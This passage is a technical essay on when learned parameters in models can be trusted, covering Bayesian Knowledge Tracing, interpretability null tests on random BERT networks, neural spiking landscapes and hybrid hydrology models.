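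All of this concerns the link between the importances and the layer's own calculation, but it does not make the importances unique given the data. The paper's experiments show this with models trained to decide whether a graph contains a triangle, three nodes that are all linked to one another. One model gave high importances to the triangle's nodes and low ones to most other nodes. Another, which used a fixed p and some different settings, gave low importances to the triangle's nodes and high ones to the others. The best runs classified 99.4% and 99.5% of the test graphs correctly. Tremblay and colleagues call the two explanations equally valid, which is true of them as descriptions of two models, but a researcher who wanted to know whether triangle nodes are "important" would get opposite answers.

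Another task, counting the green nodes in a graph, shows a milder problem. All five runs were perfect. In the run the paper displays, green nodes had higher importances than the rest, but in other solutions every node had an importance above 1,000, not necessarily related to color. Differences between importances that large hardly affect the output, because the paper's bound implies that an importance of 1,000 already keeps a node's output within 0.1% of its feature, measured against the length of the whole feature list.

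### The dispute over Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

Education researchers have argued for almost twenty years about whether the parameters of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing are unique. This model, introduced in 1995, is not a neural network. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or does not, and it has four parameters: the chance L₀ that the pupil knows the skill at the start, the chance T of learning it at each attempt, the chance G of guessing correctly without knowing it, and the chance S of slipping up despite knowing it.

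Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, presented three sets of values that predict practically the same share of correct answers at every attempt. By their count, pupils need 24 attempts to master the skill under the first set in the table below and 32 under the last. A tutoring program that stops practice at mastery would give the same pupils different amounts of practice depending on which set its software had found.

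| L₀ | T | G | S | Correct on first attempt | Correct on second attempt, if the first was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 53% | 95% |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 53% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 53% | 58% |

Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, found the reason by solving the equations. Averaged over many pupils, the share of correct answers after j earlier attempts is

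1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)^j

Guessing and initial knowledge enter the averaged curve only through the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀). This product is about 0.42 for all three sets (0.95 × 0.44, 0.65 × 0.64 and 0.42 × 0.99). The averaged curve has only three parameters, so four numbers cannot be recovered from it.

The full model, however, predicts each pupil's sequence of answers, and the tied parameter sets predict different sequences. If pupils never guess correctly, a correct first answer proves that the pupil knows the skill, so the next answer will be correct 95% of the time. If most correct answers are guesses, a correct first answer is only weak evidence that the pupil knows the skill. The last column of the table, calculated from the model's equations, shows how much the predictions differ. Van de Sande concluded that all four parameters matter once the records contain both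 correct and incorrect answers, and recommended fitting the model to individual sequences instead of averages.

In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) proved that the model is identifiable under mild conditions. They used an existing theorem on hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and influences what people observe. They called the remaining problem *semantic model degeneracy*, which occurs when the best-fitting parameter values contradict what the parameters' names mean.

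A unique value can still be degenerate. In an invented example, a program moves each pupil from easy to hard problems at a random moment. Pupils solve 70% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, and nobody learns anything. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing fits these records perfectly with G = 0.7 and S = 0.6. The state labeled "knows the skill" then means "has reached the hard problems", so each correct answer lowers the model's estimate that the pupil knows the skill. Data from more pupils would make the estimates of G and S more precise but would not correct this error.

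So uniqueness is necessary but not sufficient. Without it, we could not use the averaged curve to tell pupils who know half the words from pupils who know almost none. But even when a model has exactly one best fit, we can still give that fit the wrong name.

Researchers can exclude the worst cases with constraints. Van de Sande derived two, G + S < 1 and T < 1 − S/(1 − G), by requiring the estimate of a pupil's knowledge to behave sensibly. If G and S are both 0.4, for example, T must stay below 0.33. With T = 0.5, a wrong answer would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. The constraints remove values that contradict the parameters' names, but the plausible values that remain can still be wrong. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, 2024) still lists multiple viable sets of parameters among the problems of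 the usual fitting algorithm, seven years after the proof.

Later work casts doubt on Beck and Chang's explanation of their own experiment. They fitted the model to the records of 360 children who used a reading program, treating each of 3,532 words as a skill. The standard fit implied that a child needs 5,306 encounters to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". They blamed non-uniqueness for these numbers, but their fitting method works on individual sequences, where the tie between guessing and initial knowledge does not arise. Sparse data, a poor solution by the algorithm or a wrong model are better explanations.

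They addressed this by giving each parameter a prior, a range of values they considered realistic. The estimates fell to 16 encounters for "Rome" and 15 for "twist", while the accuracy of predictions for new children barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.620 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The priors guaranteed much of the gain in plausibility, so the lower estimates are weak evidence by themselves. A comparison with word frequency in English is more informative, because children should already know common words better. Frequency explained 1% of the variation in initial knowledge under the standard fit and 16% with the priors, even though Beck and Chang gave every word the same priors.

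## The view that learned parameters are only useful summaries

Some researchers doubt that South Street has one true price sensitivity for the analysts to find. The shop's sales come from many customers with different habits, and a single number leaves out most of those differences. According to these researchers, nobody can judge whether 2 is a good value until the chain decides what it wants to know and how much error is acceptable.

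Maxime Méloux, Giada Dirupo, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard develop this position in detail in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, revised November 2026). They call an explanation of a neural network a surrogate model because it stands in for the network. In their view, many false findings in the field arise because a network's recorded activity often fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

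### Questions, allowed explanations and errors

In this framework, researchers specify three things. The query distribution, μ, is the set of questions the explanation should answer, with a weight for each. The class of allowed explanations, ℰ, might contain all formulas of a certain form or all small parts of a network. The error measure, D, determines how much a wrong answer counts. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

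L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

The same formula works for the juice chain. In this version of the example, South Street is half the size of North Street and has a sensitivity of 1, and D is the error in bottles per week. If all the questions concern sales at €2, "full size, sensitivity 2" and "half size, sensitivity 1" both predict 100 bottles and have a risk of zero. If a fifth of the questions concern sales at €1 instead, the full-size reading predicts 400 bottles for those questions when the true number is 200, so its risk rises to 0.2 × 200 = 40 bottles. The half-size reading still has a risk of zero.

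A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that the researchers agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the whole representation. Identifiability depends on all three choices. If the questions are only about €2, the sensitivity of 2 is unique unless ℰ includes formulas with shop sizes. A tolerant error measure can also create ties. If D ignores errors of up to 10 bottles, every sensitivity from 1.9 to 2.1 is equally good at €2, even without shop sizes.

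When several explanations tie, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them. A program that returns only one has chosen it because of its settings or random start, and the tied explanations may disagree completely about questions outside μ. With limited data, the report should also include explanations that are nearly as good, either as a confidence set or with a probability for each candidate. Méloux and colleagues compare the usual practice of reporting one explanation to a clinical trial that reports an effect without a confidence interval.

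### Two pathways to the same output

The revised paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. Researchers look for the circuit, the part of the model that produces this behavior, by setting every node outside a candidate circuit to 0.

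The output still equals X if they keep only A, only B, or both. All three circuits have a risk of zero, and only the empty circuit fails. A preference for small circuits does not help them choose between A alone and B alone, because the two are equally small. Any other rule that treats the two nodes alike has the same problem. Philosophers call this overdetermination, as when two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it.

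More tests can distinguish the tied circuits. If researchers force A to 1 in the full model, the output is 1 even when X is 0. The circuit that contains only B predicts 0 because it has no A to force. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. Adding tests can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Without these extra tests, the correct conclusion is that either pathway suffices.

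Trained language models contain similar redundancy. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question about the first step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, France. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Across three small models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. A researcher who had found only one of those subsets might have concluded that the model computes the answer there.

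Such alternatives appeared in 4 of the 13 cases where the model was confident and 13 of the 15 where it was less confident, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Redundancy may therefore vary from question to question within one model.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

In the revision, Méloux and colleagues distinguish four failure modes, which call for different remedies.

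*Estimation error* comes from finite data. Researchers can ask only some of the questions in μ and record the network's activity on a limited number of inputs. In the shop example, a few months of sales might give a sensitivity of 1.7 or 2.3 instead of 2. More data of the same kind reduces this error.

*Misspecification* means that ℰ contains no good explanation. If ℰ has no formulas that include shop size, the sensitivity of 2 is the unique best answer in the example above, even though its risk is 40 bottles. The remedy is a larger class of explanations.

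*Non-identifiability* means that two or more explanations fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but asking different questions can. Analysts can also consider a narrower class of explanations, but they then need a reason to exclude the others.

The last failure is a *mismatch between estimand and claim*. The estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, and researchers can estimate it correctly but then claim something else. For example, they can measure how much a network's output changes when they switch off one component. That measurement does not show that the network stores a fact in that component, because another component might do the same job. The juice chain makes this mistake if it finds a number that predicts orders at €2 and then claims that South Street's customers are twice as sensitive to price. Better data would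 not fix this, so the analysts have to weaken the claim or run a different analysis.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

The demonstration behind the paper's title uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Méloux and colleagues gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged each sentence's activations over all its words and word pieces, then applied two standard analyses.

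One analysis looked for the directions along which the averaged activations varied most, and several of these correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. The probe predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate parts, to find apparently meaningful features in random networks.

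The probe succeeds because a random network turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different lists of numbers, and does so the same way every time. The probe can learn which lists tend to come with negative reviews. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but that information was already in the words, and the network has not learned to represent sentiment.

### Why twenty random networks are enough

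Méloux and colleagues turn the demonstration into a test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then give B copies of the network random weights, apply the same method to each, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be as likely as any of the random networks to score highest. With 20 random networks, its probability of doing so would be 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 19, the smallest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, so at least 20 are needed to get below the threshold.

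With the minimum of 20 random networks, a single one that matches the trained network raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, up to four can match it and p still stays below 0.05. Using more random networks makes it easier to detect a real but modest difference, but the rate of false alarms stays under control with any number.

In a larger sentiment experiment, Méloux and colleagues used 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. The result shows that beating chance was the wrong standard. It does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since a probe on averaged activations may be a poor way to detect it.

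A finding can also hold only in a weaker form. Researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to word pieces before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept these embeddings and randomized the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by that point, so training had given them some geographical structure, but much of what the probe found was already present in the embeddings.

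The choice of random comparison also matters, as Yavuz found with another set of neurons. A small model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, setting the same 12 to zero reduced the preference by 24%. These results alone would have suggested that the neurons contained knowledge about capitals.

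Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, and the answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activation whatever the country. The model needed that constant signal to answer well, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or Stockholm. A comparison with random neurons could not have shown this, because it tests whether the group matters, not what information the group carries. Méloux and colleagues likewise advise researchers to say which null they used, and call passing a random-network test a very low bar.

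### Whether a network represents anything outside itself

All these tests concern what happens inside a network. But scientists who name a parameter want to learn about things outside it, such as shops, rivers or pupils, and philosophers disagree about whether a trained network represents those things at all.

Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argued in 2023 that a neural network can teach us about its subject in the way a toy model does. An economist's model with two goods and perfectly informed buyers resembles no real market, yet economists learn from it because they know how to translate its results into claims about markets. For Sullivan, a network doesn't need to resemble its subject either, as long as someone can supply the translation. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) concludes that networks represent their targets and should count as highly idealized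 models.

Kieval objects in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that scientists who use standard networks don't normally make such a translation. They divide a toy model into parts, decide what each part stands for, and reason from the parts to the world. With a standard network, they enter the data and read off the prediction without having to interpret any weights. Kieval does not think that probes and similar tools fill the gap. These tools can show that a network uses some piece of information, but this explains the network, and scientists may still have no usable account of the thing it predicts.

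Kieval makes an exception for networks whose design reflects knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, contains a constraint based on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two amino acids cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third. Kieval calls such choices indirect characterization. They give scientists some reason to believe that the network has learned real structure, even if nobody can read the details, although later evidence can overturn that reason.

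Hybrid models go further in this direction than AlphaFold2, because their designers have said what individual parameters stand for. The juice formula has the translation that Kieval finds missing in standard networks. But a parameter with a defined meaning can still have an incorrect value. In the invented tutoring example, the state labeled "knows the skill" had a clear meaning, but the fitted values described pupils who had moved on to harder problems. People who regard parameters as summaries can accept that a summary represents the world and still hold that it can be useful for some questions and misleading for others.

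### The realist reply

Realists answer that a network carries out one definite computation, regardless of what anyone wants to know about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. Realists about a network's knowledge of the world can also appeal to its success. According to the no miracles argument, if a scientific theory predicts remarkably well, the best explanation is that it is approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, argue that a version of this reasoning holds for AI systems such as AlphaFold2.

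The example with two pathways seems to support the realists, because both pathways existed all along and the tie disappeared when researchers asked better questions. Some ties may also be less serious than they look. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that standard methods recover circuits with different structures that implement the same computation. If that were generally true, two research groups could find different circuits and still agree about what the network does. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own differing circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

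Méloux and colleagues agree that once μ, ℰ and D are fixed, the best explanation is an objective property of the system and may be unique, but they reject the idea that one explanation is correct for every purpose. They also point out that in the small example they already knew which nodes to force. In a large network, a redundant pathway may matter only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in general which interventions would reveal it. Answering a broader set of questions also takes more data.

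The example raises another difficulty for realists, because the only winning circuit contains both A and B, which make up the model's whole interior. An explanation of a language model that had to be correct under every possible intervention might be almost as complicated as the model itself. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. An explanation that people can use will therefore have to leave things out, and someone will have to choose what to leave out.

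Freeborn (2026) takes a position between the two in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He argues that networks often contain internal models that track real patterns, but that these models tend to use different variables from the ones natural to the subject and consist of fragments that each work in a limited area. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) attributes the fragments to training. Networks can fit data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to replace it once the predictions are good. If Freeborn is right, a network may have learned something real about price and demand even if no single number inside it is the price sensitivity.

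The realist has a stronger case for named parameters than for circuits, because analysts can choose which questions to ask about a shop without affecting the answers. South Street would sell some definite number of bottles in a given week at €1, whether or not the chain's formula can express it.

### Usefulness still needs a comparison

Someone who wants only a useful number can reasonably skip null controls for some uses. If the chain uses South Street's value of 2 only to decide how much juice to order at a price of €2, the analysts can test it by comparing the predicted orders with sales in weeks the model has not seen. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the number measures price sensitivity or shop size.

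Accurate orders at €2 provide no evidence that the chain can use the same number to decide where to cut prices. The null control with shuffled prices would test this. If the gap between the two shops remained after shuffling, the number would have been useful for orders because it stood in for something other than the response to price, and the chain would have no reason to use it to choose shops for price cuts.

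Explaining what made something useful also requires a comparison. The probe on the random BERT sorts reviews better than chance, so a company could reasonably use it for that purpose. But before citing the probe's accuracy as a reason to pay for a trained model, the company would need to know how much accuracy the random one already provides. The test against random networks therefore matters as much to people who want useful summaries as to realists.

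Calling a parameter a summary also limits the conclusions researchers can later draw from it. Suppose the analysts defend the value 2 as a convenient number for stock orders, then correlate the shops' values with the number of nearby rivals and report that competition makes customers more sensitive to price. They are now treating the parameter as a fact about customers, and its usefulness for stock orders does not support that.

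## Does accurate prediction show that the parameters are right?

Accurate predictions and sensible equations do not guarantee that a model's parameters are right. Neuroscientists and hydrologists who tested this found models that predicted very well even though their contents were wrong. Researchers often cite both to defend their interpretation of a named parameter, and the argument has some force, because a badly wrong value should eventually cause bad predictions.

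### A landscape behind the spikes

Neurons communicate through spikes, brief electrical pulses that look irregular even when an animal repeats the same task. Neuroscientists try to infer the hidden process that produces them. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, used models in which this process resembles a ball rolling through a hilly landscape while random pushes knock it about. The ball's position x stands for the state of a brain area and changes according to

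dx/dt = −D × Φ′(x) + √(2D) × ξ(t)

where Φ(x) is the height of the landscape at x, Φ′(x) its slope, ξ(t) random noise and D the noise strength. Each position has a firing rate f(x), and spikes occur at random at that rate. A valley is a state in which activity tends to stay, so the number of valleys amounts to a scientific claim about the brain area.

Genkin and Engel tested whether training recovers the right landscape by choosing one themselves and generating spikes from it. They gave the training program the spikes, D and f(x), but not the landscape. Training changes the estimated landscape in small steps, and after some steps it closely matched the true one. Further training added features that the true landscape did not have, which came from chance patterns in the limited sample of spikes. When the researchers generated fresh spikes at every step, training reliably recovered the true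 landscape.

The usual safeguard is to choose the training step at which the model best predicts held-out data. Here, accuracy on those data rose quickly and then reached a long plateau, where models with different landscapes predicted almost equally well. The overfitted models could also generate artificial spikes with virtually the same basic statistics as those from the true model.

Genkin and Engel repeated the simulation with new spikes from the same landscape. In some repetitions the best-predicting model matched the truth, and in others it had false features. The data used to select the model also contain noise, so on a nearly flat plateau small random differences determine which model scores highest. Common techniques against overfitting did not solve the problem. More data made it less likely, but the risk was still substantial with the amounts that real experiments produce.

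### Training on two halves of the data

Genkin and Engel therefore selected models by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half and comparing the two landscapes. True features should appear in every sample from the same process, whereas chance patterns differ from one sample to the next. Retraining on the same data with a new seed would not distinguish the two, because the data would still contain the same chance patterns.

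The models shouldn't be matched by training step, since training may find the same valley after 200 steps in one half and after 500 in the other. Genkin and Engel matched them by complexity, defined as the negative entropy of the ball's paths. Entropy measures how spread out the possible paths are. On flat ground the ball can wander anywhere, so the entropy is high and the complexity is low. Hills and valleys restrict its paths, which lowers the entropy and raises the complexity.

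The landscapes from the two halves of the data overlapped closely up to a certain model complexity, then diverged because each model had begun to fit the noise in its own half. In the simulations, the models at that complexity closely matched the true landscape.

The researchers then analyzed recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys fixating on a point. Activity there alternates between vigorous and faint spiking. This could reflect a single valley in which activity drifts up and down, or two valleys with jumps between them. The models that predicted best differed between the full data and the two halves, so relying on prediction could have led to different conclusions from different parts of one recording. The models selected for consistency had two valleys in every case and also agreed across recording channels. Nobody knows the true landscape of a monkey's cortex, so the evidence that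 the method picks the right model still comes from the simulations.

### Errors that both halves share

Agreement between halves of the data helps rule out noise but not a wrong assumption, because both fits make the same assumption. For example, if the analysts use the original juice formula and split the weeks at €2 into two halves, South Street's sensitivity comes out near 2 in both, even if the shop is merely small.

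Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, produced an error of this type while extending the method to decisions. In their simulation, a trial ends when the ball reaches the left or right edge of the landscape, which represents a choice. The true landscape was a plain slope. When they left out the part of the model that makes every trial end at an edge, the learned landscape had a large barrier near the right edge. Under the incomplete model, this false landscape fitted the 200 trials better than the true one. Because the barrier compensated for the missing part rather than for chance patterns, fits to two halves of the data should both contain it.

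Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, applied the test on a larger scale to real recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had to judge whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green and touch the matching target. The researchers trained one model on the even-numbered trials and another on the odd-numbered ones. They took the limit for acceptable disagreement between the two models from synthetic data, where that limit had reliably selected the true model.

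They accepted the results for 184 of 216 neurons. For 168 of these, the landscape had exactly one barrier in each of the four conditions, which combined an easy or hard checkerboard with a left or right target. The barrier stood between the starting point and the wrong choice.

For 31 of the remaining neurons, the selected model either missed the decision signal or produced opposite results in the two halves. One neuron and two of the 30 groups of neurons had overfitted models despite the test. These models implied reaction times of about 10 milliseconds, although the monkeys took about 500. They fitted new data about as well as the training data, so an ordinary check of predictions would not have detected the overfitting.

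The researchers also had evidence that did not depend on how well the models fitted the spikes. The models for groups of neurons predicted the monkeys' choices, which were never used in training, with a median accuracy of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better than a standard classifier trained on the choices. This supports calling x a "decision variable", though it is less direct evidence for the shape of the barrier.

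### Nothing missing, but something added

Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, found a similar weakness in a common neuroscience test, in which a model is given the activity of some neurons and must predict the activity of held-out neurons recorded at the same time. They generated data from a "teacher", a simple model that cycles through four hidden states with occasional deviations. Then they trained 400 "students" with 4 to 15 states on those data. All the students predicted the held-out neurons well.

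The researchers could infer the teacher's state well from every student's states, and best from those of the students that predicted best. Inferring a student's states from the teacher's worked for some students and failed for others, with little relation to how well the students predicted. One student with eight states contained the correct cycle, but also a side branch that led into it. The extra states produced the same firing as the real ones, so they didn't harm the predictions. Good prediction was evidence that the model contained the true states, but not that all of its states were real.

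Dabholkar and Barak propose a second test that penalizes surplus states. They freeze the trained model and use only a few trials, six in their main example, to learn how its states relate to a new set of neurons. If a neuron fires half the time in a certain state and the trials contain 12 observations of that state, the estimated firing probability is typically off by about 0.14. If a student has split the state into two copies, each copy gets about six observations, and the typical error grows to 0.20. Among students that predicted almost as well as the teacher, those with fewer surplus dynamics did better on this test.

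The two tests help researchers choose among models that predict equally well, which the usual score cannot do. Neither test shows whether the teacher's kind of model suits a real brain.

### Rivers with the wrong physics

The models of neurons could take almost any form within their frameworks, whereas the equations in a hybrid model should rule out many false solutions. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested this by replacing good equations with bad ones and measuring how much worse the predictions became.

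The hybrid model is based on SHM, a conventional model of a river basin with stores for snow, soil water and three speeds of flow. Eight parameters control how water moves between them. In the hybrid version, an LSTM, a neural network with an internal memory, takes the weather and the basin's characteristics as input and sets all eight parameters anew each day. A quantity such as the soil's storage capacity can therefore change from one day to the next.

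The hydrologists also built two worse versions. One replaced all the stores with a single bucket. The other, called NonSense, sent water through the ground in an implausible order, starting with the store that normally drains most slowly and ending in the soil. They trained the networks on British river data from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on data from 669 basins from 1998 to 2008. For comparison, they fitted each physical model without a network, using a separate set of parameters for each basin and keeping them fixed over time.

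| Physical part | Flow score, fixed parameters | Flow score, parameters set daily by the network | Hybrid's correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The values are medians over the basins, and the flow score is the one used for PECAN, where 1 is perfect. With fixed parameters, models with more plausible physics scored higher. When the network controlled the parameters, the single bucket did slightly better than SHM, and NonSense beat the conventional model with fixed parameters in 60% of the basins. An LSTM with no physical part scored 0.87. PECAN's relaxed version was a milder case, with better forecasts but less distinct stores.

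The score of 0.84 is weak evidence that water moves through British soils as SHM describes, because a model with the stores in the wrong order scored nearly as high.

The network could not get around one constraint, and such a constraint lowers the score when the data conflict with it. None of the physical models lets the network correct the recorded rainfall, whereas an LSTM alone can compensate for rainfall records that are too high or too low. The hybrid with SHM scored below zero in 44 basins, and the LSTM alone in only 3. Of those 44 basins, 37 were also among the worst for SHM with fixed parameters, which led Acuña Espinoza and colleagues to suspect faulty input data.

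### Recovering soil moisture without training on it

A common argument for hybrid models is that they also estimate quantities they were not trained on. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in the hybrid's soil store with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past soil moisture and other land conditions. The median correlation was 0.86 for SHM and 0.85 for NonSense (last column of the table), so the high correlation is not strong support for SHM. SHM with fixed parameters also reached 0.86, so the network had not improved the estimate.

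The hydrologists attribute the high correlations to the inputs. Soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, and every version of the model receives both. The soil moisture estimate may still be useful, but it cannot show which model has the right structure.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also examined how the parameters changed over time. They argue that if the equations were perfect, the best parameters would be constant, so daily changes may mean the network is compensating for faults in the equations. In one basin, the parameters mostly followed the seasons, and one changed in a direction consistent with dry soil conducting water less easily. In another, most parameters jumped from day to day, and the score rose from 0.73 with fixed parameters to 0.90. Soils do change over the year, so the seasonal changes may be partly real, but the daily jumps are much harder to explain as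 changes in the soil.

The hydrologists conclude that the network "partially" compromises the physical meaning. They think a well-built physical model keeps some of that meaning, but that nobody should use the accuracy of such hybrids to choose between competing physical explanations.

### Measuring how much the network compensates

Looking at parameter curves basin by basin does not give a general measure. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, developed one and tried it first on an invented river with a single store. The store fills with rain, loses water to evaporation multiplied by α, and releases the flow

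Q = S^β / k

where S is the stored water. They set α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and k = 24 and calculated the flow from real rain and evaporation records. When the network's physical part had these same equations, the network could have varied the parameters every day but kept them almost constant, at the true values.

Other versions had the wrong equations but predicted the flow almost as well. One used a simple proportional outflow, Q = S/k, with an overflow limit. The network could reproduce the true outflow by varying k. Ignoring the overflow, this requires k = 24/S^0.2, which is 24 when the store holds 1 unit of water and 12 when it holds 32. The learned k did fall during high flow and rise during low flow. It changed because the formula had the wrong exponent, but a hydrologist might have concluded that the basin's soil changes after heavy rain and makes it drain faster.

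To measure this compensation, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues calculate the entropy of the network's hidden states, the internal numbers that it updates every day:

H = −∫ p(h) log p(h) dh

Here p(h) describes how often the hidden states take each combination of values h. If a single number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its entropy is 0. If it stays within a tenth of that range, its entropy is −2.3 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Lower entropy therefore means less activity. The hydrologists use the entropy of the hidden states because physical models have different numbers of parameters, so the parameters' entropies are hard to compare. The baseline is an LSTM without a physical part. In the invented river, the true equations brought the entropy below this baseline, and the two versions with the wrong outflow formula raised it.

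On the real British basins, the physical models mostly raised the entropy. The median was −151.2 nats for the LSTM alone, −128.2 with NonSense, −113.1 with SHM and −111.0 with the single bucket. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, and the hybrid with SHM had the lowest in only 8. In most places, the equations seem to have made the network's task harder. Unlike in the invented river, though, the models did not all predict equally well across the real basins, as the hydrologists acknowledge, so some of the difference in entropy may reflect how well each model learned the task.

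A network can also have low entropy without using the equations as intended. In basin 73014, NonSense had the lowest entropy of the four models because its network had found an easy way to bypass the model's stores. The soil store immediately passes on any water above its capacity. The network kept adjusting the capacity to match the amount of water already there, so new water went straight through. The capacity in this basin was 398.6 millimeters with fixed parameters and averaged 83.5 millimeters with the network, and neither value should be read as a property of the soil.

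The same thing happened to the conventional model. In that basin, the network left SHM's slowest store almost unused and sent most of the water through the fastest one. The predicted flow was nearly the same as with fixed parameters, so a hydrologist who compared only the flow curves would have assumed that the stores still worked as designed.

### When a good fit is evidence

A good fit supports an equation only if a wrong equation would have fitted worse. On the British rivers, NonSense scored far below SHM when the parameters stayed fixed, but it no longer fitted worse when a network that saw the same weather as the equations could reset every parameter each day. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tested SHM with a network that could change only one of its eight parameters. The score rose only slightly above that of the model with all eight fixed, so the equations still mostly determined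 the predictions.

By this standard, the lending model of Farrell and colleagues does better than the river hybrids. Its network did not take the interest rate as an input, so it could not adjust the sensitivity from offer to offer to compensate for a badly wrong curve. A good fit is therefore some evidence for the curve over the rates that the lender tried.

In the invented river, the network kept the parameters constant even though it could change them, which is better evidence that they are right than accuracy alone. However, those data contained no noise, and a constant value can also mean that the network has switched off part of the model. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues added an unnecessary threshold to the true equations, the network set it to zero and left it there. That was correct in this case, but on real data the network could also remove a process that exists.

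Several sets of parameter values may fit the data, even when the network cannot override the model's equations. For instance, an epidemic model can reproduce the course of an outbreak with the wrong links between regions. Comparing the values fitted to each half of the data will expose those that depend on noise, but not those that the model's assumptions bias in the same direction both times.

The juice chain can use the hydrologists' method of deliberately damaging a formula. Its analysts would delete the price from the repaired version, which has a size for each shop. If the juice always costs €2, the forecasts stay exactly as accurate, so their accuracy was not evidence for any price sensitivity. If prices vary and customers respond to them, the forecasts get worse, provided that the network computing B does not see the price.

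## What recovering known values from synthetic data shows

Nobody knows exactly how much water a British soil holds or what landscape underlies a monkey's neural spikes. To compare learned values with true ones, researchers therefore have to choose the true values themselves and generate synthetic data from them, as Nowak did for AllotNet. A good result in such a parameter recovery test shows that the training method can find the values if the model's equations are correct. Most recovery tests don't test whether the equations are correct, because the same equations generated the data.

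### The protocol

Psychologists use recovery tests routinely, and *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* gives their basic recipe: simulate data with known values, fit the model and compare. For a network that learns one value per entity, the full procedure is:

1. Fit the model to the real data and note the range of the learned values. Draw true values for the simulated entities from that range.
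2. Simulate data sets with as many entities and observations as the real one, the same gaps and noise, and the same correlations between inputs.
3. Train the model on each simulated data set from several seeds, with the settings used for the real data.
4. Compare learned and true values, and report the bias, slope, rank correlation and interval coverage of each parameter.

The *bias* is the average difference between learned and true values. The *slope* of the best straight line through a plot of learned against true values should be close to 1. *Rank correlation* measures how well the learned values preserve the true order of the entities. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals.

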